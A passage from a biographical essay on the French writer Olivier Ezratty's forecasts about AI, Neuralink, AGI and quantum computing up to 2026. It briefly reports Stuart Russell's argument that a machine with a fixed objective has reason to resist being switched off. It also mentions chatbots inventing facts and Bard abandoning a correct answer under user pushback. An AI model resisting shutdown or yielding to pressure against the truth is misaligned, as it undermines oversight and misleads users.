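The public readily calls people experts, and Ezratty had benefited from this. The channel TV5 Monde introduced him as an AI specialist in May 2016. In *Revue de presse et événements*, a list of his public appearances, he remarks that he wasn't really one, but that the label stuck quickly after nine articles and an ebook. In October 2017 he questioned the label altogether, saying that looking for an "AI expert" had become like looking for an "expert in software" because the field contains so many specialities.

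A forecaster's lack of expertise, or an inflated job title such as the ones the press gave Kurzweil at Google, is a reason for listeners to be careful when they cannot check the argument themselves, but it does not refute the forecast. If a forecaster presents data and a calculation, critics have to find the mistake in them, as Ezratty did with Alexandre's hundredfold claim. Building neural networks is also a different skill from estimating what they will do in twenty years. Yann LeCun, whom Ezratty recommended, and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they publicly disagree about how soon machines will surpass people.

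His criticism of Kurzweil's method is stronger. According to Ezratty, Kurzweil surveys the research that is current when he writes a book and extrapolates from it. This can work for technologies already within reach, but the forecasts fail when the research takes longer than planned. Ezratty's example was nanotechnology, whose potential people had greatly overestimated about fifteen years earlier.

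The example counts against Kurzweil's forecasts of particular inventions, such as microscopic robots in the bloodstream. It counts less against his date for human-level AI, which he based mainly on the price of computing. That price had a long record of measurements, and nanotechnology had nothing comparable. He also expected brain research to produce the software in time. This was the part of his AI forecast most like nanotechnology, but developers found a way to proceed without that research.

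Ezratty admitted that it is hard to argue with people who say that anything is possible. He saw an ongoing conflict between forecasters who look at the broad trend and specialists who look at the details, but thought it was a mistake to treat the two views as mutually exclusive.

### On stage in Paris and Bordeaux

On 11 December 2017, Ezratty debated Laurent Alexandre, one of the broad-trend forecasters, at Startup Contest, an event at the Bobino theatre in Paris. Gaétan Raoul covered the debate for the site Objets Connectés, which billed it in the headline as an "AI fight" ("combat de l'IA").

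Alexandre had just published *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The war of intelligences"). It opens with the claim that evolution gave humans intelligence as their means of surviving in the wild, and that they now dominate through it. The review *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), in the journal Hegel, credits Alexandre with a solid basis for thinking about how human intelligence developed, and describes his ideas about the future as very personal and based on hypotheses. The book's title sets human and artificial intelligence against each other, whereas Ezratty had written that September that they complement each other.

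In March 2018, Ezratty and Fanny Bouton gave the opening talk at La Grande Jonction in Bordeaux. They discussed where robots and AI really stood between fiction and reality, using self-driving vehicles, humanoid robots and AGI as case studies. Mikaël Lozano reported on the talk for La Tribune. According to Ezratty, the pair presented the theme again at the business school HEC that September, comparing science fiction with the science.

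### Neuralink

The last of the twelve myths is that people will soon connect their brains to AI. Kurzweil had imagined this in a 1999 book, and Elon Musk's company Neuralink made it a commercial project. Some people concluded that schools would become obsolete once children had Musk's microprocessors in their heads. Ezratty replied that Neuralink was making simple electrodes, which would more likely be used to treat degenerative brain diseases.

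Doctors already used electrodes in this way. More than 100,000 patients worldwide had received deep brain stimulation, which can help people with Parkinson's disease to control their movements. Neuralink's long-term aim was much more ambitious, and Ezratty set out the four levels of connection the company had in mind:

- a person spells out a query in thought, and the answer appears as text in the visual cortex;
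- the answer becomes knowledge directly, without any reading;
- information arrives when needed, and the person cannot tell whether it came from memory or from the cloud;
- the person gains an understanding of whole complex systems in the same way.

Only the first level seemed feasible to him with existing knowledge of the brain. He also saw a contradiction in Musk's reasoning. Musk wanted to link people to AI so that AI would not overtake them, but a hostile AGI could use the same link to take control of the brain.

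Ezratty estimated the pace of progress from electrode counts. The best systems in 2017 had a few hundred electrodes and measured about 500 neurons, and Neuralink wanted up to a million electrodes. He calculated that if the density doubled every 18 months, systems would reach a million electrodes in 2034. In practice, doubling had taken seven years, and at that rate they would reach a million in the 2090s.

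Two years later, *Ce que prépare Neuralink* (Ezratty, 2019) examined the company's first prototype, which had 3,072 electrodes on 96 flexible threads. A robot resembling a sewing machine had implanted such threads in rats. Neuralink also planned to put small chips in the patient's head, so Ezratty's earlier remark that it made only electrodes was no longer true. The chips amplified and digitised signals but contained no AI. He concluded that the company would mostly repair disabilities first, and that any link with AI would probably stay limited to getting information in and out. He considered controlling people's moods both the most feasible use and the most objectionable.

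To show why nobody could write a book into a person's memory, he calculated that connecting just 1% of the brain's synapses would take 6 trillion connections and a bundle of threads 43 centimetres on each side. That result assumes threads with a cross-section of one square micrometre, although he had given their thickness as 4 to 6 micrometres. At that thickness the bundle would be at least 1.7 metres on each side, so his error weakened his own argument. He ended by conceding that he might lack imagination.

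Musk had hoped to begin human tests by the end of 2020, a date Ezratty doubted. His company first implanted its device, which had 1,024 electrodes, in a person in January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a computer cursor and play chess. An increase from a few hundred to about a thousand in seven years is between one and two doublings, much closer to the slow rate Ezratty reported than to the fast one.

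According to a column by the Bloomberg writer Parmy Olson, Musk has since said that he would increase production of the implants as part of an effort to let humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. In a note on neurotechnology, the United Nations (ONU, 2025) expected brain–computer interfaces to spread into daily life well beyond medicine. Arbaugh's implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, but even the first of Neuralink's four levels would also require writing the answer into the visual cortex.

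## AI risk and large language models: his record up to 2026

Ezratty wrote far less about whether advanced AI would be dangerous than about when it would arrive. In 2015 he mentioned the fears of Elon Musk, who had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and of Bill Gates, who could not understand why some people were unconcerned. He came closest to the subject himself that October, when he remarked on "a real existential question" if AI multiplied very quickly. In 2017 he wrote that a hostile AGI could take over a brain through an implant, but he meant this as an objection to Neuralink rather than a warning about AGI.

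### Meeting Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is one of the best-known academics to warn about advanced AI. In October 2017, he gave a keynote at the Hello Tomorrow conference in Paris and joined a panel with Laurent Alexandre and Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament then working on a national AI plan. Ezratty (2017) reports in *L'innovation scientifique à Hello Tomorrow 2017* that Russell talked mainly about the risks of AI and how to avoid them, much as he had in a recent TED talk. In that TED talk, Russell argued that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

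Ezratty gave no opinion on this argument. When he met Russell, he asked instead what had become of symbolic AI now that deep learning was so popular. About 70% of the current edition of Russell's textbook covered symbolic methods and automated reasoning. Russell answered that neural networks were not yet suited to reasoning, and Ezratty added that the subject had become almost taboo. He expected neural networks to stay in favour until people realised they were not enough for AGI, which was "coveted or feared" depending on one's point of view.

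He also asked whether AlphaGo Zero's methods could work for protein folding. Russell thought it was not impossible, but Ezratty doubted that Russell had really studied the question. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the structure of many proteins, though its design differed from AlphaGo Zero's.

Ezratty was more impatient with the other panellists. Alexandre insisted that politicians urgently needed to take up AI, and Ezratty asked what exactly they were supposed to do. He wrote that Villani offered little beyond a few stock phrases. Ezratty did not discuss Russell's technical proposal.

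### OpenAI and the Partnership on AI

In 2017 Ezratty argued that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, which both promised to make AI safe, should be seen as lobbying to forestall regulation.

Both organisations described their purpose differently. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI to benefit humanity. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practices, improve public understanding and provide a forum for discussion.

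His interpretation fits the Partnership better than OpenAI. Large companies that write their own voluntary guidelines have an obvious interest in avoiding binding rules, while OpenAI had no product to protect when it began. But this doesn't prove that avoiding regulation was the companies' motive, and they may also have been sincerely concerned.

Later events give him some support. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In July 2023 it promised to give research on controlling superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Voluntary commitments can lapse when a company's priorities change. But if the aim was to prevent regulation, it failed in Europe, where the AI Act became law in 2024.

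In December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, Ezratty wrote that because OpenAI had been created to develop a sort of responsible AI, people were entitled to ask questions about a chatbot that invented facts without warning. He was judging OpenAI by an aim he had largely discounted five years earlier.

### Quantum technologies and hype

By then Ezratty was working only on quantum technologies. In *Métaprévisions 2023*, he mentioned his 1,132-page English-language book on the subject, more than 90 podcasts with Fanny Bouton, and his part in launching the Quantum Energy Initiative, which studies the energy use of quantum technologies. He still kept a "critical and distant" eye on AI.

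Ezratty was now writing about hype in his own field. In the blog post *Mitigating the quantum hype*, he worried that exaggerated promises, followed by disappointing results, could cut short long-term investment in quantum research. The paper of the same name (Ezratty, 2022) compares quantum computing with earlier waves of enthusiasm, including symbolic AI in the 1980s, consumer 3D printing and 3D television. He thought hype does damage when the promises are too large and results take too long, but is not bad in itself, because it attracts money and talented people.

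The consulting firm Gartner's "hype curve" shows expectations for a new technology rising to a peak, collapsing, and then recovering as the technology matures. Ezratty objected that Gartner had added a bell curve of publicity to an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which measure different things. He also objected that the curve implies every technology eventually succeeds, because it leaves out those that failed completely. He had made similar points in his 2015 articles on exponential curves, about putting brains and processors on one scale and about curves that look alike at the start.

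He continued to check forecasts by working out what they would require. A researcher at IBM expected 300 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units each built from many physical qubits, by 2030. Ezratty calculated that this would take at least 300,000 physical qubits, or about 66 linked machines with 4,500 qubits each, and told readers to calm down ("On se calme !"). His own predictions covered only the following year and relied on information already public, "because it's safer". For example, he expected IBM to release its Condor and Heron processors in 2023, and the company presented both that December.

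In the 2022 paper, Ezratty also thought that AI developers had considered ethics and environmental effects "mostly as an afterthought", and he wanted the quantum field to consider them earlier. In his own version of the hype curve, he put AGI in a zone of long-term, high uncertainty, along with nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and quantum computing. These technologies might succeed after decades of slow progress or might fail for good. He did not mean this as a dismissal, since he had chosen to work on quantum computing himself.

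### First reactions to ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared nine months after he drew that chart. In December 2022, Ezratty called it capable but a compulsive liar ("performant mais mythomane"). He already used it often to describe quantum algorithms, which it did fairly well. He thought it was close to passing the Turing test, Kurzweil's milestone for 2029. But when he asked about himself, it produced an entirely false biography, and when he asked for sources, it gave websites that did not exist.

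Ezratty repeated his 2017 argument that AI depends on human knowledge, and warned that ChatGPT had limited symbolic reasoning. He thought such chatbots could replace quite a few customer service agents, but did not expect them to do away with teachers. He had "some doubts" about predictions that the next model, GPT-4, would cause a major economic shock in all knowledge professions. He reasoned that wide access to knowledge online had not made people better educated or more self-reliant on average.

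This comparison is weak because a search engine helps only people willing to learn from what they find, whereas a language model can write a letter or computer program for them. Ezratty himself predicted in 2015 that knowledge workers would be among the next to lose their jobs.

### AGI "around the corner"

A year later, Ezratty (2024) wrote in *How can AI, LLMs and quantum science empower each other?*, a blog post of 26 January, that ChatGPT had disappointed him at first, but that the GPT-4 version had proved useful for far more of his work than he had thought possible. The post also contains his most direct statements on AGI since the release of ChatGPT. "We are not far from obtaining some forms of AGI," he wrote, although he found the notion poorly defined. Later in the post he wrote, "It looks like AGI is around the corner in a few years."

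That is a large change from his position in 2017, or even in February 2022. He does not mention his earlier articles on AGI in the post or explain why he had changed his mind, but the speed of progress clearly impressed him. He thought language models were improving much faster than quantum computers.

The change is smaller than it appears, because he still thought language models did not truly reason. In his view, they reproduced patterns of reasoning from their training texts, and developers added steps and rules around them. He therefore called the chatbots "highly hybridized" AI. In 2017 he had thought the best systems often combined several techniques, so he could expect AGI within years and still believe that a neural network alone would not be enough.

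Ezratty's evidence is in the paper behind the post, *How AI, LLMs and quantum science can empower each other?* He asked chatbots whether the atom rubidium-87 is a boson or a fermion, which depends on whether its total number of protons, neutrons and electrons is even or odd. The total is even, so it is a boson. Google's Bard changed its answer to fermion, with an inconsistent explanation, when he said he had heard otherwise.

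He also asked them how many machines are needed to make 100 items in 100 minutes if five machines make five items in five minutes. ChatGPT correctly answered five, Bard answered 100 and Meta's Llama answered 20.

In the paper, Ezratty described three routes to AGI. Developers could train language models on still more data, combine them with symbolic AI, or replace them with a different kind of system, as Yann LeCun was trying to do. He expected further breakthroughs, but called AGI "still a vague concept" and noted that people disagreed on whether it needed a physical connection with the world. He did not repeat his 2016 suggestion that AGI might include emotions and desires, so the AGI he described in 2024 may have been easier to achieve than the earlier one.

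He also discussed a proposal by Google researchers to rate AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. He reported that they placed current language models at level 2 of 5, "competent", meaning at least as good as the median adult. But they gave the models that level only for some tasks, and rated ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "emerging", as general systems.

His forecast of AGI in "a few years" is also vaguer than the predictions he tested in the past, since it gives no date and no way to tell whether AGI has arrived. In the same post, he expected the next version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5, in 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

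### Existential risk and the open letters

Ezratty has made no known statement since 2022 on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, or on the two best-known open letters about AI from 2023. The first, in March, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Musk and Russell. The second, in May, was a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which Russell and Gates signed.

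Ezratty's remarks on related subjects do not show whether he agrees with Russell. In the 2024 paper, he mentioned that Google's levels of AGI could help people assess the risks of using it, and wrote that it would be up to us to make good use of advanced AI. He listed security, safety, trust and ethics as problems with language models, especially in health care, and described how developers train them to follow ethical rules. When he wrote of AI's "doomsayers", he meant people who predicted a collapse in enthusiasm for language models, not people who feared a catastrophe.

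### Uses, energy and industry

Most of Ezratty's other public comments on AI since 2022 concern its practical uses, its energy consumption or the industry. The September 2026 edition of his list of press and public appearances, which he says is not exhaustive, contains mainly items on quantum technologies. He spoke about the effect of language models on these technologies at a national strategy day in Paris in March 2024, and about AI and quantum computing at the France Quantum conference that May. In June he gave a similar talk in Brest, *comment l'intelligence artificielle contribue au développement de l'informatique quantique ?* (Ezratty, 2024), and Inside Quantum Technology announced another in New York for October. He also co-wrote *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* with Bhardwaj, Binosi and many others (2025). His video interview with Godefroy Troude, recorded in February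 2024 and more than two hours long, was mainly about his life, career and sources of inspiration.

Ezratty expected AI to help quantum research far more than quantum computers would help AI. In the 2024 paper, he gave a simple "no" to the idea that quantum computers would make language models more efficient in the short to medium term. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, while IBM's quantum computers had an equivalent clock speed of only 2 to 15 kHz. Quantum computers were better suited to difficult problems with little data, such as simulating molecules.

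Energy use connects his two fields. In January 2024 he complained that the energy consumption of large language models was poorly documented. The science site Futura interviewed him in February 2025 about the AI data centres that President Macron had announced for France, and called the energy challenge "considerable" in its headline. Atlantico interviewed him in July 2026 about Europe's place in the industry. In its headline, it called Europe the big loser in AI and said that Europe was betting on quantum technology instead.

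He gave his most detailed recent account of language models in a talk on 4 June 2026, at a day in honour of the physicist Philippe Grangier. In the slides, *l’intelligence artificielle dans la pratique scientifique*, Ezratty (2026) rated the models he had used with Grangier at bachelor's level in 2024, master's level in 2025 and "early-PhD" level in 2026, by which time they could review scientific papers and even other reviews. These are one user's impressions. Several slides on the limits of AI reasoning display text generated by Anthropic's Claude, so those slides are weaker evidence of his own opinion.

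He also thought that the kind of errors models made had changed. Three years earlier, they had invented papers and facts. Now he compared disagreeing with a model to disagreeing with a specialist, a student or a colleague, who may or may not correct the mistake. He still warned about invented references and "slop", by which he meant bloated, low-quality AI output. He advised scientists to compare models with humans, keep testing their limits and beware of intellectual laziness.

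One example in the talk was a physics paper that Grangier wrote with help from Google's Gemini. Grangier had Claude review it, Ezratty got more reviews from Microsoft's Copilot, and Grangier then asked Claude to review those. Grangier also asked some mathematicians for their opinion, but they did not reply.
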